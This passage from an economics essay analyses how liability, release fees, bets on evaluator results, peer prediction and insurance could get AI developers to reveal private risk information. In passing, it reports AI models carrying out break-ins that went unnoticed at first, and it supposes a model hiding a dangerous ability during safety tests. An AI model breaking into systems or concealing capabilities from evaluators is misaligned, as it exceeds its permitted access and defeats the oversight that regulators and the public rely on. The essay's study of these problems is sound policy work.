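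Suppose the law makes the developer pay for half of any harm. When the evaluator's signal is bad, a developer with a good signal expects harm of 8 and pays 4, so release is worth 6 to it. A developer with a bad signal expects harm of 14 and pays 7, so release is worth 3. At any fee between 3 and 6, the first developer pays the fee and releases its model, and the second does neither. This gives the first-best value of 3. The fee and the damages only move money between parties, so they don't reduce the total.

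| Share of harm the developer pays | Worth of release, good signal | Worth of release, bad signal | Fees that give the first-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 | None, except by luck at exactly 10 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 8.6 | Between 8.6 and 9.2 |
| 50% | 6 | 3 | Between 3 and 6 |
| 75% | 4 | −0.5 | No fee needed |
| 100% | 2 | −4 | No fee needed |

*All rows assume that the evaluator's signal is bad.*

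The smaller the share of the harm a developer must pay for, the more precisely the regulator must know the developer's profit to set a fee that works. When the developer is liable for half the harm, a fee of 5 is especially appealing because it takes half the profit. The developer then keeps half the profit and pays for half the harm, so it gains from release exactly when society as a whole does.

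Under full liability, the developer can make the release decision itself, but only if it sees the evaluator's result first. Without that result, a developer with a bad signal expects average harm of 11 and never releases its model, even when the evaluator's signal is good and release would be worth 2 in total. The average value then drops from 3 to 2.5, the same as when the regulator follows the evaluator alone.

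### When the developer also knows its profit

So far the regulator has known that release earns the developer 10. In practice, the developer knows far more than the regulator about its customers, its costs and how soon a rival will catch up. Suppose the profit is either 12 or 9, and only the developer knows which. Suppose also that the evaluator's signal is bad and the developer pays half the harm.

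| Profit | Expected harm | Worth of release to the developer | Total if released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 12 | 14 | 5 | −2 |
| 9 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| 9 | 14 | 2 | −5 |

The developers in the two middle rows both value release at 5, so they have the same reasons to accept or refuse any fee, but only the one with a profit of 9 should release its model. If the four rows are equally likely, the first-best has an average value of (4 + 1) / 4 = 1.25. With a fee of 6, only the developer in the first row releases, and the average value is 1. With a fee of 4, every developer except the one in the last row releases, and the average value is 0.75. The regulator does best with the higher fee, even though it prevents the release of a safe but less profitable model.

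A more elaborate scheme would not help. Suppose the profit in the second row is 12.2, so that the developer with the dangerous model values release at 5.2. A scheme that gets developers to report honestly must give this developer at least as high a chance of release as the one that values release at 5. If the developer at 5 would pay for a higher chance, the developer at 5.2 would too, because any increase is worth more to it. But efficiency requires giving the developer at 5.2 the lower chance, since its model does more harm than good.

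With only the four types in the table, raising the share to 60 percent would solve the problem. The two middle developers would then value release at 3.6 and 4.2, and a fee of 4 would separate them. But if profit and harm can take any value within a range, then at any share below 100 percent, some developer whose release does net harm will value it more than one whose release does net good. At 90 percent, a developer with a profit of 13.8 and expected harm of 14 values release at 1.2, while one with a profit of 8.3 and harm of 8 values it at only 1.1. Such mistakes do little damage, though, because the total gain or loss from release is close to zero in both cases. A share close to 100 percent may therefore be good enough when perfect efficiency is out of reach.

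### The Jehiel–Moldovanu theorem

*Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2001) proves that the difficulty is general. When a party's private information has more than one dimension and affects other people, an efficient and incentive-compatible mechanism exists only if a *congruence condition* holds. The condition requires that one piece of information make up for another at the same rate for the party as for everyone together. At half liability, a developer needs 3 more in profit to make up for 6 more in expected harm, whereas everyone together needs 6 more, so the condition fails.

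The proof represents a developer's expected gain as the height of a hill on a map, with profit on one axis and expected harm on the other. If the developer is liable for half the harm and the scheme makes it report honestly, one more unit of profit raises the height by the chance of release, and one more unit of harm lowers it by half that chance. The height gained between two points on a hill is the same by every path, which requires the chance of release to stay constant along lines where profit rises by 1 for every 2 units of harm. Efficiency requires it to stay constant along lines where profit rises by 1 for every unit of harm. Unless the liability share is 100 percent, a rule can meet both requirements only if the chance of release does not depend on the developer's information.

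The condition also matters when profit is public but the developer can release a model in several ways. Suppose it can offer the model as an online service or publish the weights, and has separate information about the harm from each. It pays for half the harm from the online service, where logs show who did what, but only a tenth of the harm from published weights. Bad news about the service costs the developer five times as much as equally bad news about the weights, although both matter equally to the public. The condition fails, so no scheme of reports and fees can always achieve the best choice among offering the service, publishing the weights and holding the model back. If the developer paid for the same share of the harm in both cases, the condition would hold.

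In the working-paper version, Jehiel and Moldovanu (1999) separately consider the case where someone has information that affects others but not themselves. A developer without liability is in this position, and efficiency is again impossible. They also show that the congruence condition almost never holds by chance. It does hold if values are private, as they are under full liability, because the developer then compensates everyone else for the harm. Unlike the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, their result does not depend on requiring budget balance or voluntary participation, so neither subsidies nor compulsion can restore efficiency.

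But the theorem depends on the parties' signals being independent, which Jehiel and Moldovanu call its "most seriously restrictive assumption". The results of two examinations of the same AI model will usually be correlated, so payments that depend on another party's report may achieve what fees cannot.

Schemes that exploit correlation need accurate information about what each party believes about the others. A regulator might prefer a rule under which honesty is the best choice whatever the other parties know, which economists call *ex post implementation*. Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006) showed in *The Limits of ex post Implementation* that if private information has several dimensions and affects others, the only deterministic rules that generally meet this standard lead to the same decision whatever anyone reports. A regulator using such a rule for AI would have to either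 allow the release of every model or block them all.

That is less of a problem in the release example, where a fee charged only after a bad signal from the evaluator meets the standard and the decision still depends on what the developer knows. The fee works because the evaluator in the example has no stake in the release. The 2006 theorem excludes such exact indifference as a special case. If evaluators care about harm, their reputation or the next contract, as most probably do, the theorem becomes more relevant. In a supplement, Jehiel and colleagues show that a weaker standard may be attainable when each party sees only the others' actions and can infer little about the information behind them.

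### When a single number is enough

The outlook is better if the developer's private information can be summarized as one number. In *Efficient Auctions* (2000), Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin designed auctions that give goods to the bidders who value them most, even when one bidder's information affects what the goods are worth to others. They assumed that each bidder's signal is a single number and that it affects the bidder's own valuation more than anyone else's, which economists call a *single-crossing condition*. In Jehiel and Moldovanu's version for decisions in general, information that makes one option more attractive relative to another for the person who has it must also do so for everyone combined. The signals need not be independent, and the payments do not depend on how likely each signal is.

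The first liability example meets this condition because profit is publicly known and a bad signal lowers the value of release both to the developer and to society as a whole. The two effects can differ in size as long as they go in the same direction.

The developer's gain from releasing a model and the total value of the release may move in opposite directions if the developer's private information is about how capable the model is, because a more capable model can be both more profitable and more dangerous. Suppose the less capable version of a model earns 9 and causes expected harm of 8, while the more capable version earns 13 and causes expected harm of 14. The total value of release is then 1 for the less capable version and −1 for the more capable one. If the developer is liable for half the harm, release is worth 5 to it with the less capable version and 6 with the more capable one,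 so any fee high enough to stop release of the more capable version also stops release of the less capable one. Once the developer pays for more than two-thirds of the harm, it gains more from releasing the less capable version. At 80 percent, release is worth 2.6 to it with the less capable version and 1.8 with the more capable one, so a fee of 2 stops only the release of the more capable version.

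One number probably can't capture what a developer knows about a frontier model, since the developer may know separate things about how useful it is for cyberattacks, how useful it is for biological weapons and how much it will earn. But if the only options are to release the model or hold it back, the regulator can still find the second-best by using the developer's own value of release as the single number, as with the fee of 6 in the four-row example. Jehiel and Moldovanu warn that finding the second-best becomes much harder with three or more options.

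### Paying after the harm is known

The impossibility results concern schemes in which payments depend only on what the parties report before the decision. In the mechanism Mezzetti (2004) proposes in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, the parties still report their information before the decision, but they make the final payments after seeing how the decision has affected them. With this order, an efficient mechanism exists even if signals are independent.

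An earlier paper, Mezzetti's *Auction Design with Interdependent Valuations* (2003), illustrates the idea with two firms that want to drill for oil on the same land. Only the first firm knows how much oil there is. It would earn 2 per unit, while the second would earn 4 per unit but has a fixed cost of 2, so the second should drill if there is more than one unit. But the more oil there is, the more the first firm wants to keep the land, so no payment based on its report alone gives it a reason to tell the truth. Mezzetti instead lets the second firm drill if the first reports more than one unit, then pays the first firm whatever profit the second reports. The first firm now receives the profit whichever firm drills, so it wants the more profitable one to have the land.

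Applied to AI, this mechanism amounts to full liability. The developer reports its signal, the regulator decides whether to allow release, and the developer later pays for all the harm that other people report. A developer with a profit of 12 and expected harm of 14 loses 2 by releasing its model, while one with a profit of 9 and expected harm of 8 gains 1. Each developer's interest therefore matches what is best overall, and the regulator does not need to know the profit. If a dangerous model happens to hurt nobody, its developer pays nothing, but a risk-neutral developer considers only the average payment. Mezzetti adds that the mechanism gives people the right incentive to gather information before the decision, because they bear the full consequences of what they fail to find out.

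A regulator that can observe profits afterwards can get the same result with less than full liability. Suppose it taxes half the profit from release and makes the developer pay for half the harm. The developer with a profit of 12 and harm of 14 then loses 1 by releasing its model, and the one with a profit of 9 and harm of 8 gains 0.5. The tax rate and the developer's share of the harm must add up to 100 percent. Such a tax would be hard to administer, because companies can move profits between products and countries, and much of what a developer gains from an early release, such as market position, may never be recorded as profit from that model.

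In the final stage of Mezzetti's mechanism, what people receive does not depend on their own reports of how the decision affected them, so they have no reason to lie but also no reason to be careful. *A strict ex-post incentive compatible mechanism for interdependent valuations* modifies the mechanism so that they strictly prefer honesty, but it relies on a weaker kind of equilibrium, which does not require everyone's behaviour to remain rational after an unexpected move. Real victims of AI, by contrast, gain by exaggerating if they keep the damages, but many will not bother to file a claim if they don't. Courts deal with exaggeration by demanding proof, which takes time and money.

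Voluntary participation can also be a problem. *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values* (Kunimoto and Zhang, 2020) gives an example in which a generalized form of Mezzetti's mechanism is efficient and leads to honest reporting, but never guarantees that both the buyer and the seller want to take part. This matters more for private contracts, such as one between a developer and a company that wants to use its model, than for liability law, which applies without the developer's consent.

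### Harms that are slow or hard to trace

Payments after the fact work only if someone can observe the harm and link it to a developer. If courts can trace only half the harm to its source, a developer that is fully liable by law pays for only half the harm in practice, and the regulator again cannot tell apart the two developers who value release at 5. Doubling the damages would correct this if the developer can pay them and the courts know what share of the harm goes untraced. But the developer can influence that share, for example by keeping fewer logs, and may not know the share either. Anthropic at first missed break-ins by its own models, and a break-in is easier to trace than a gradual loss of trust in online information or a weapon built with help from several models.

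Delay also weakens liability. A company that discounts future payments by 10 percent a year values a payment due in ten years at about 39 percent of its amount. Courts can add interest, but the company may no longer exist when the payment is due.

Much of the harm from AI also passes through a user who could have prevented it. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, compare liability for users with liability for developers. In their model, a user such as a doctor or an engineer decides whether to act on an AI's recommendation and whether to spend effort checking it first. The developer decides how much to invest in accuracy. Making users liable for harm to third parties gives them the right incentives to check the output and choose well. But then the developer has no reason to invest in accuracy, because users can't observe the investment and won't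 pay more for it. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that users should be liable only when getting them to check the output is critical, and that developers should be liable once the technology is accurate enough without such checks.

The model covers false outputs, such as invented legal cases, rather than catastrophes, but it shows a drawback of splitting liability between developers and users. The larger the share of liability that users bear, the less a developer gains by releasing a safe system rather than a dangerous one. European law has moved only partly towards developer liability. The revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability, under which victims need not prove fault, to software and AI systems. But the EU withdrew a separate AI Liability Directive that would have presumed AI operators to be at fault for a broad range of damage.

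### Catastrophes larger than the developer's assets

A company that cannot pay for the harm it causes is *judgment-proof*. Suppose the expected harm in the release example comes from a single possible disaster that would cost 1,000. After a bad signal from the evaluator, the probability of disaster is 0.8 percent if the developer's signal is good and 1.4 percent if it is bad, so the expected harms are still 8 and 14. If the developer owns only 100, it expects to pay only 0.8 or 1.4. It is legally liable for all the harm but expects to pay only 10 percent of it, and only fees between 8.6 and 9.2 still separate the two signals.

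If the possible disaster costs 100,000 but is less likely, so that the expected harm is the same as in the other cases, the effective share is a thousandth. The fee must then lie between 9.986 and 9.992, so the regulator would have to know the developer's profit to within about 0.06 percent. A matching profit tax would have to take 99.9 percent. Liability fails here because the harm is concentrated in one event that the developer could not pay for.

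One response is for courts to award punitive damages for smaller harms correlated with uninsurable ones, a proposal by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil that Trout (2024) discusses in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*. Suppose certain minor incidents are ten times as likely as the disaster of 1,000, so their probability is 8 percent after a good signal and 14 percent after a bad one. If the developer owes damages of 100 for each incident, it expects to pay 8 or 14, the same as if it could pay for the disaster itself, and it owns enough to pay these damages.

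Trout raises four objections to the proposal: such damages would be legally unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process, suitable smaller harms may be hard to find, courts would estimate the correlations inconsistently, and developers might find it safer to invest in lawyers than in safety. The proposal may have another problem, because a developer facing damages of 100 for a minor incident has a strong reason to hide it, and many near-misses appear only in the developer's own logs. The developer might also prevent the minor incidents without making the disaster any less likely.

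Another response is to collect the money in advance. Trout proposes a compulsory government programme that would charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on the estimated risk of disaster. In return, the government would cover losses that no insurer will. The United States had a cruder programme for nuclear power, which set each plant's fee by multiplying its maximum output by a fixed number. Trout points out that this gave operators no reason to be more careful once they had chosen the size of the plant.

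To set a fee by risk, someone has to estimate the risk, and the developer often knows the most about it. Trout would survey independent experts and the developers themselves, using a scoring method that rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. Developers would still want to understate their own risks. In the example, a fee based on the developer's own estimate would fall from 14 to 8 if the developer hid a bad signal, so the survey would have to pay it more than 6 for answering honestly. Trout's alternative is to calculate each developer's fee without using its own answers. But if the fee depended only on the evaluator's signal, developers would release their models only when that signal was good, which yields the same 2.5 as following the evaluator alone. The programme would pay for disasters and reward safety measures that outsiders can see, but it would not get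 developers to reveal what only they know.

Private insurance has the same difficulty. If an insurer covers all the harm at a premium that doesn't depend on the developer's signal, victims get paid, but the developer gains as much from a dangerous release as from a safe one. To avoid this, the insurer must charge riskier developers more or make them bear part of the loss. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (*AI Governance through Markets*, 2025) expect insurance to reward careful developers, and suggest that catastrophe bonds could spread very large losses among investors. They also list obstacles to pricing the risk, including opaque models, unclear liability law and failures that spread because many companies rely on the same underlying model.

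Taxes on risky development face similar limits. Guerreiro and his co-authors derive taxes that would lead developers to make efficient choices, but stress that these are hard to apply when developers have limited liability or hold different beliefs from the rest of society. No payment after the fact can work for the worst outcomes. Trout notes that governments, too, are judgment-proof against existential risks, since there might be nobody left to collect.

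### Fryer's menu of regulatory tracks

Roland Fryer, an economist at Harvard, has made the most prominent recent proposal to apply mechanism design to AI regulation. His article *The Economics of Regulating AI*, which the Wall Street Journal published in March 2026, starts from the private information that companies hold and regulators lack. His main evidence that current rules do harm comes from hiring. Companies he works with have abandoned hiring algorithms because they feared liability under broad laws against discrimination, though he says the algorithms produced more meritocratic results than human judgment alone. This is one adviser's account of his own clients, and it concerns a very different risk from a catastrophe.

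Fryer would let companies choose between two regulatory tracks. On one, a company opens itself fully to a certified auditor in exchange for lighter rules. On the other, it keeps its secrets but is strictly liable, with penalties that match the actual harm to society. A safe company should choose the audit because it has little to lose from one, while a risky company should choose liability because an audit would expose it and ruin it. The regulator would learn from these choices which companies are risky.

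By the revelation principle, a menu can achieve no more than a scheme in which developers report their private information directly, so the Jehiel–Moldovanu theorem also applies to menus of fees and permissions. Fryer's menu can achieve more because both tracks use information the developer does not control, from an auditor on one track and from actual harm on the other.

Whether the menu works depends on whether the risky developer can pay damages. Suppose the evaluator's signal is bad, an audit costs 1 and always uncovers a developer's bad signal, and audited developers pay no damages. A developer with a good signal earns 9 on the audit track and only 2 on the liability track, so it chooses the audit. A developer with a bad signal would lose 4 on the liability track and therefore holds its model back. The menu leads to the right release decisions, but liability alone would too, without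 the cost of audits.

Suppose that courts can collect at most 6 from the developer. A developer with a bad signal then gains 4 on the liability track, so it chooses that track and releases its model. The regulator has learned that the model is dangerous, but its rules allow the release. If developers must choose a track only when the evaluator's signal is bad, the average value is (8 + 2 + 1 − 4) / 4 = 1.75, which is worse than the 2.5 from following the evaluator. Closing the liability track raises the average to 2.75, because the developer with a bad signal no longer applies for release. A regulator that adopts Fryer's menu should therefore admit a developer to the liability track only if it can show that it could pay for the worst harm its model might cause, either from its own assets or through insurance priced to its risk.

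## Checking the developer's report against the evaluator's

Two developers that value release equally respond in the same way to any fee, even if only one of them has a dangerous model. But they may expect different results from the evaluator. If two examinations of the same model usually agree, a developer that has found a problem thinks the evaluator is more likely to find one too. A regulator can therefore offer a bet on the evaluator's result that only a developer whose own examination found no problem would accept.

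Jacques Cremer and Richard McLean worked out this idea for auctions in papers of 1985 and 1988. In the 1988 paper, *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, they considered bidders who know something about each other that the seller does not. They identified the conditions under which the seller can earn as much on average as if it knew what every bidder was willing to pay, so that bidders gain nothing from secrecy.

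### A bet on the evaluator's result

In the release example, the developer earns 10 from release, and the harm to others is 2, 8 or 14 when zero, one or two signals are bad. Suppose the developer's and evaluator's signals are each still equally likely to be good or bad, but now match with probability *q*, which is greater than one-half. The evaluator reports honestly, and the developer must report before it learns the evaluator's result. A developer that reports a good signal receives (1 − *q*)*m* if the evaluator's signal is also good and pays *qm* if it is bad, where *m* sets the size of the bet. A developer that reports a bad signal makes no bet.

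If the developer has a good signal and reports it, the evaluator agrees with probability *q*. The average result of the bet is *q*(1 − *q*)*m* − (1 − *q*)*qm* = 0, so an honest developer breaks even on average. If the developer has a bad signal and lies, the evaluator agrees with probability only 1 − *q*, and the average result is (1 − *q*)²*m* − *q*²*m* = −(2*q* − 1)*m*. To deter a lie worth *G* to the developer, *m* must be at least *G*/(2*q* − 1), so the payment on disagreement, *qm*, must be at least *qG*/(2*q* − 1).

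The table sets *G* at 10, the developer's entire profit. This is a conservative choice, because a developer that admits a bad signal is still allowed to release when the evaluator's signal is good.

| Probability of a match | Received on agreement | Paid on disagreement | Value of the developer's signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.25 | 11.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 7.5 | 17.5 | 0.30 |
| 0.55 | 45 | 55 | 0.45 |
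| 0.51 | 245 | 255 | 0.49 |

The last column compares the first-best, now 2 + 2*q*, with the 1 + 3*q* that the regulator gets by following the evaluator alone, a difference of 1 − *q*. The penalties are largest when the developer's signal is most useful, because a signal that poorly predicts the evaluator's result is also one the evaluator cannot replace.

The bet also works when the regulator doesn't know the developer's profit. Suppose the profit is either 12 or 9, as in the earlier example where no simple fee worked, and the developer pays no damages. Once the bet makes the developer report its signal honestly, the regulator can charge a release fee equal to the expected harm given both signals. If the evaluator's signal is bad, the fee is 8 for a developer with a good signal and 14 for one with a bad signal. Developers with good signals then release their models at either profit, and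 those with bad signals never do, which is the right decision in all four cases. Lying lowers the fee by at most 6, so at *q* = 0.7 a payment of 10.5 on disagreement is enough to deter it. The Jehiel–Moldovanu theorem does not rule this out because it assumes independent signals.

A regulator that knew the profit could go further and take all of it. If the profit is 10 and *q* is 0.7, release is worth 10 to a developer with a good signal and 3 on average to one with a bad signal. The regulator could charge them these amounts and add a similar bet for those reporting bad signals, so that nobody gains by choosing the wrong charge. The seller does this in Cremer and McLean's auctions. A regulator has little reason to copy it, since developers would then earn nothing from building models.

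### Which beliefs a bet can tell apart

With more than two types of developer, different beliefs are not always enough for the regulator to tell them apart. Suppose a developer can have a good, mixed or bad signal, and so expects a good result from the evaluator with probability 70, 50 or 30 percent. To single out the developer with the mixed signal, the regulator needs to offer a bet on the evaluator's result that breaks even for a developer at 50 percent and loses money for one at 30 or 70. No such bet exists, because a bet that breaks even at 50 percent and loses money at 30 must make money at 70.

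The general requirement is *convex independence*, which means no type's beliefs are a weighted average of the other types' beliefs. *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon, 2019) gives a short proof that this is enough when the number of types is finite. Each type then has a bet that breaks even for that type and loses money for every other, and the designer only has to make the bet large enough.

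More detailed evaluation results make the condition easier to meet. Suppose the developer's signal and the evaluator's grade can each be good, mixed or bad. The developer expects the grade to match its signal with probability 60 percent and to be each of the other two with probability 20 percent. A bet that pays 4 if the grade is mixed and loses 6 otherwise breaks even for a developer with a mixed signal, while a developer with a good or bad signal loses 4 on average. If the evaluator has at least as many possible grades as the developer has types, almost every set of beliefs meets the condition.

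McAfee and Reny (1992), in *Correlated Information and Mechanism Design*, extended the result to cases with infinitely many types, as when the type is a probability of disaster that can take any value in a range. A suitable menu of bets can make each party's gain from secrecy as small as the designer likes. Lopomo and colleagues found an example in which the designer cannot reduce this gain to exactly zero, even with infinitely many bets. They also point out that a tiny gain does not guarantee that each type chooses the bet meant for it, so a regulator that cares more about honest reports than about money needs to check this separately.

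McAfee and Reny also showed that two people can bargain efficiently if their information is related in certain ways. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem therefore does not rule out an efficient agreement if a developer's cost of granting access helps to predict what access is worth to the evaluator, as it may when the developer's logs contain something alarming.

### Penalties that are too large to pay

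Cremer and McLean themselves called their result "counterfactual", in a passage quoted in *Incentive Compatibility and Belief Restrictions* (Ollár and Penta, 2025). People in real markets do profit from what only they know. Much of the later literature is about which assumption is responsible for this mismatch.

The fair bet may fail in practice because of the size of the payments it requires. If a developer can pay at most 30, the bet deters a gain of 10 only when *q* is at least 0.6. Legal caps on fines can lower that maximum further. Robert (1991), in *Continuity in auction design*, showed that when bidders have limited liability or dislike risk, the seller's profit changes smoothly as the correlation weakens. A very weak correlation is then worth very little to the seller, whereas in Cremer and McLean's model any correlation can be enough.

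The regulator can reduce the penalty by making the bet unfair to honest developers. At *q* = 0.55, with the penalty capped at 30, it could reduce the payment for agreement from 45 to about 14. A lying developer would still lose about 10 on average, but an honest developer with a good signal would now lose about 5.6. A developer whose safe model earns less than 5.6 might hold it back or falsely report a bad signal, so the regulator would again turn away safe but less profitable models.

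Risk aversion has a similar effect. Even in a fair bet, an honest developer at *q* = 0.55 has a 45 percent chance of paying 55. A large company might accept this if the sum is small compared with its assets, but a start-up probably would not, even if it is sure of its own results.

### What the regulator has to know about beliefs

To set a fair bet, the regulator needs to know *q*. Suppose it believes *q* is 0.7 and sets the payments at 7.5 and 17.5, but the true value is 0.6. An honest developer with a good signal loses 2.5 on average. A developer that lies loses 7.5 on average, less than the 10 it may gain from the lie. A larger bet would deter the lie but also increase the honest developer's loss.

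A rough idea of *q* may still be enough. Suppose the regulator knows only that *q* is between 0.6 and 0.7. It can pay the developer 20 on agreement and charge it 30 on disagreement. If *q* is 0.6, an honest developer breaks even on average and a liar loses 10. If *q* is 0.7, an honest developer earns 5 on average and a liar loses 15. Honesty is the better choice in both cases, but an honest developer makes a profit when *q* is above 0.6.

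Ollár and Penta reach a similar conclusion for a broad class of problems in which each party's information is a single number. The designer needs to know only how each party's expectation of some average feature of the others' information changes with that party's own information. It can then make any decision rule compatible with honest reporting, at least if payments have no limit. The parties usually still gain something from secrecy, but less as the designer learns more about their beliefs. But *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon, 2018) shows that a designer who is too uncertain about the parties' beliefs may have to offer everyone the same contract.

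The regulator could also estimate *q* from past cases. *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014) finds that a seller can replace exact knowledge of the probabilities with a fairly small number of samples. Samples are harder to get for frontier AI. With 30 past models and a true match rate of 0.6, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.09. Both the models and the tests would also have changed since then. The regulator would also need to know what developers actually found in those cases, rather than what they reported.

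### Dangers the evaluator's test would miss

A bet can separate two developers only if they expect different results from the evaluator. *The relevance of private information in mechanism design* (Neeman, 2004) argues that people with the same beliefs may well have different stakes. In its example, two people decide whether to pay for a shared project that each values at either 0 or 1, and their valuations match with probability two-thirds. A suitable bet ensures that the project goes ahead whenever it is worth its cost. Neeman then adds a type of person who values the project at 0 but has the same beliefs as someone who values it at 1. No bet can separate these two types, so a person who values the project can pose as one who doesn't and let the other pay. A worthwhile project then sometimes fails to go ahead, and the chance that it does go ahead falls towards zero as the group grows.

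This limits how much money a regulator can extract from a developer with a private profit, but it doesn't have to distort the release decision. In the example with profits of 12 and 9, both developers with good signals have the same beliefs about the evaluator, so the regulator can't use the bet to learn which one earns more. The regulator doesn't need to know, because each developer decides whether to release by comparing its own profit with the fee.

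The same problem is much more serious when developers who expect the same report from the evaluator have models that are not equally dangerous. Suppose a developer knows that its model hides a dangerous ability during tests. It expects the evaluator to report a good result with probability 0.7, just as the developer of a safe model does. The bet is fair to both, so the first developer expects to lose nothing by claiming a good signal, however high the penalty. The same is true of a developer that knows about a biological risk when the evaluator tests only for cyberattacks. Checking one report against the other can get a developer to reveal what it thinks the evaluator might find, but not dangers that only the developer could find.

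Economists disagree about how often, in theory, people's beliefs reveal their stakes. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, showed that the answer depends on which family of possible beliefs one considers, and argued that beliefs rarely reveal stakes in a suitably broad family. *Beliefs, Payoffs, Information* argues the opposite for models in which people derive their beliefs from their information, using a different mathematical definition of "typical". For a regulator, how much developers' beliefs differ matters more than whether they differ at all. If two developers' beliefs differ only slightly, they still meet the theory's condition, but the penalty needed to tell them apart might exceed any company's assets.

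### When the evaluator may not be honest

The analysis so far assumes that the evaluator reports honestly. An evaluator on a flat fee has no reason to lie, but also no financial reason to test carefully. The regulator could give it a similar bet on the developer's report. With both bets in place, honesty is the best choice for each if it expects the other to be honest. But if each expects the other always to report a good signal, doing the same pays more than honesty. At *q* = 0.7 and *m* = 25, the developer would then be allowed to release every time and earn another 7.5 for agreeing with the evaluator. The two could settle on this without an explicit deal, though payments between them would make it easier.

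One way around the evaluator's incentives is to base the bet on something nobody reports strategically. *On the optimal use of correlated information in contractual design* (Danau and Vinella, 2016) builds on a 1988 result by Michael Riordan and David Sappington, in which the bet depends on a public signal that arrives later. Each type receives a reward for one value of the signal and the same punishment for all the others. For AI, the signal might be the number of serious incidents in the six months after release. But an unreleased model produces no such signal, and the developer may learn of an incident before anyone else and be slow to disclose it.

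The regulator can also check evaluators against each other, without involving the developer. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, designed a method for this called *peer prediction*, mainly for product reviews and academic refereeing. Applied to AI models, their numerical example assumes that half of all models are safe, and that a safe model passes any one evaluator's test with probability 85 percent and an unsafe one with probability 45 percent. An evaluator whose test the model has failed still expects another evaluator to report a pass with probability 54 percent. If the regulator simply paid for agreement, this evaluator would do best to report a pass.

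Peer prediction instead treats each report as a forecast of what another evaluator will report. After a reported failure, the regulator calculates a 54 percent chance that the other evaluator reports a pass. After a reported pass, the chance is 71 percent. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast assigned to the other evaluator's actual report. An evaluator that saw a failure scores −0.69 on average if it reports a failure and about −0.75 if it reports a pass. The honest report scores higher because 54 percent is the evaluator's own estimate, and a logarithmic score is highest on average when the forecast matches the evaluator's beliefs.

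The difference is small, so the regulator must multiply the scores for them to influence evaluators. If an evaluator would gain 10 from a pleased client by reporting a pass, the multiplier has to be almost 150. The multiplier must also be large enough to make testing worthwhile. An evaluator that skips the test and always reports a pass scores only about 0.024 lower on average than one that tests and reports honestly, so if a test costs 1, the multiplier must be above about 41. The regulator can add a fixed payment so that evaluators are willing to take part. With at least three evaluators, it can also balance its budget by having each one fund another's score, provided that no evaluator's report can affect the score it funds.

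Like the bet between developer and evaluator, peer prediction has several equilibria. If every evaluator always reports a pass, each one scores −0.34, which is better than the average of −0.63 from testing and reporting honestly. No evaluator gains by being the first to report a failure. Miller and colleagues note that a scheme is easier to run if the regulator has independent information, because it can then pay evaluators for predicting that information. A regulator might therefore run some tests itself and base part of every evaluator's pay on how well they predict the results.

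### The Bayesian truth serum and Trout's insurance programme

Peer prediction requires the regulator to know how likely each result is for safe and unsafe models, but Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004) does not. Respondents answer a question and predict how others will answer it. They earn points for accurate predictions and for giving an answer that is more common than the group predicted.

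Suppose a group is asked whether a certain disaster has more than a 1 percent chance of happening within ten years. The group predicts that 25 percent will answer yes, but 40 percent do. Each yes scores the logarithm of 40/25, or 0.47, and each no scores the logarithm of 60/75, or −0.22. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who believes the answer is yes expects more yes answers than someone who believes it is no, and so expects the group's prediction to be too low.

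Honesty is again only one equilibrium. If everyone reported the opposite of their opinion, the scores would be the same, and nobody would gain by being honest alone. In a review of such methods, Lehmann (2024) concludes that most need more empirical testing, which is difficult because most are too complex to explain easily to participants.

Trout would use the truth serum to set the fees in his compulsory insurance programme for AI disasters. The programme would cover developers whose training runs exceed a threshold of *effective compute*, which is the number of computing operations multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of the algorithms. It would work in these steps:

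1. A government agency estimates how much damage each of several disasters would do.
2. At regular intervals, perhaps every year, the government asks experts and developers how likely each disaster is. A typical question would be how likely a disaster is within a certain time for an AI trained with a given amount of compute.
3. The truth serum determines what respondents earn for their answers.
4. The agency combines the estimates of damage and probability into a scale of fees, which stays fixed until the next survey.
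5. Each developer pays a fee for every training run above the threshold. A developer that did not answer the last survey may not train a new frontier model, and one that has answered several in a row may get a small discount.

Trout would spend the revenue on AI programmes in the public interest. One would match developers' contributions to safety research, with larger top-ups for projects that have many contributors.

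To keep developers from understating the risks, Trout would either pay much more for good answers or ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee. Most respondents would be experts without conflicts of interest, so that everyone expects honest answers from the majority. He would also fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers modestly. Participants would be forbidden to run their own survey of the experts just before the official one, because they could then predict the answers without relying on their own information.

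Trout expects the survey to be cheaper than having the government inspect developers and make its own estimates. It could also be more secure, because developers would reveal what their information implies about risk but not the information itself. But leaving a developer's answers out of the calculation of its own fee gives it a reason to exaggerate the risk, because those answers still affect its competitors' fees. Trout mentions this incentive as a reason developers would find it hard to collude on low estimates, but it also rewards them for answering dishonestly.

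The survey is also poorly suited to information that only one developer has. Suppose a developer finds a near-miss in its own logs that raises its estimate of the risk. The experts have not seen the logs, so the developer has no reason to expect more of them to answer yes than before. It therefore expects to earn nothing extra by switching to the honest answer, and even a small saving on its fee would be enough to make it keep quiet. A question about all models of a given size also gives a careful developer the same fee as a careless one. Trout's survey could be a good way to collect what many specialists partly know, which would be valuable when no insurer can price the risk. Trout says that it needs more testing, although the studies so far agree with the theory.

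### When a second evaluator helps

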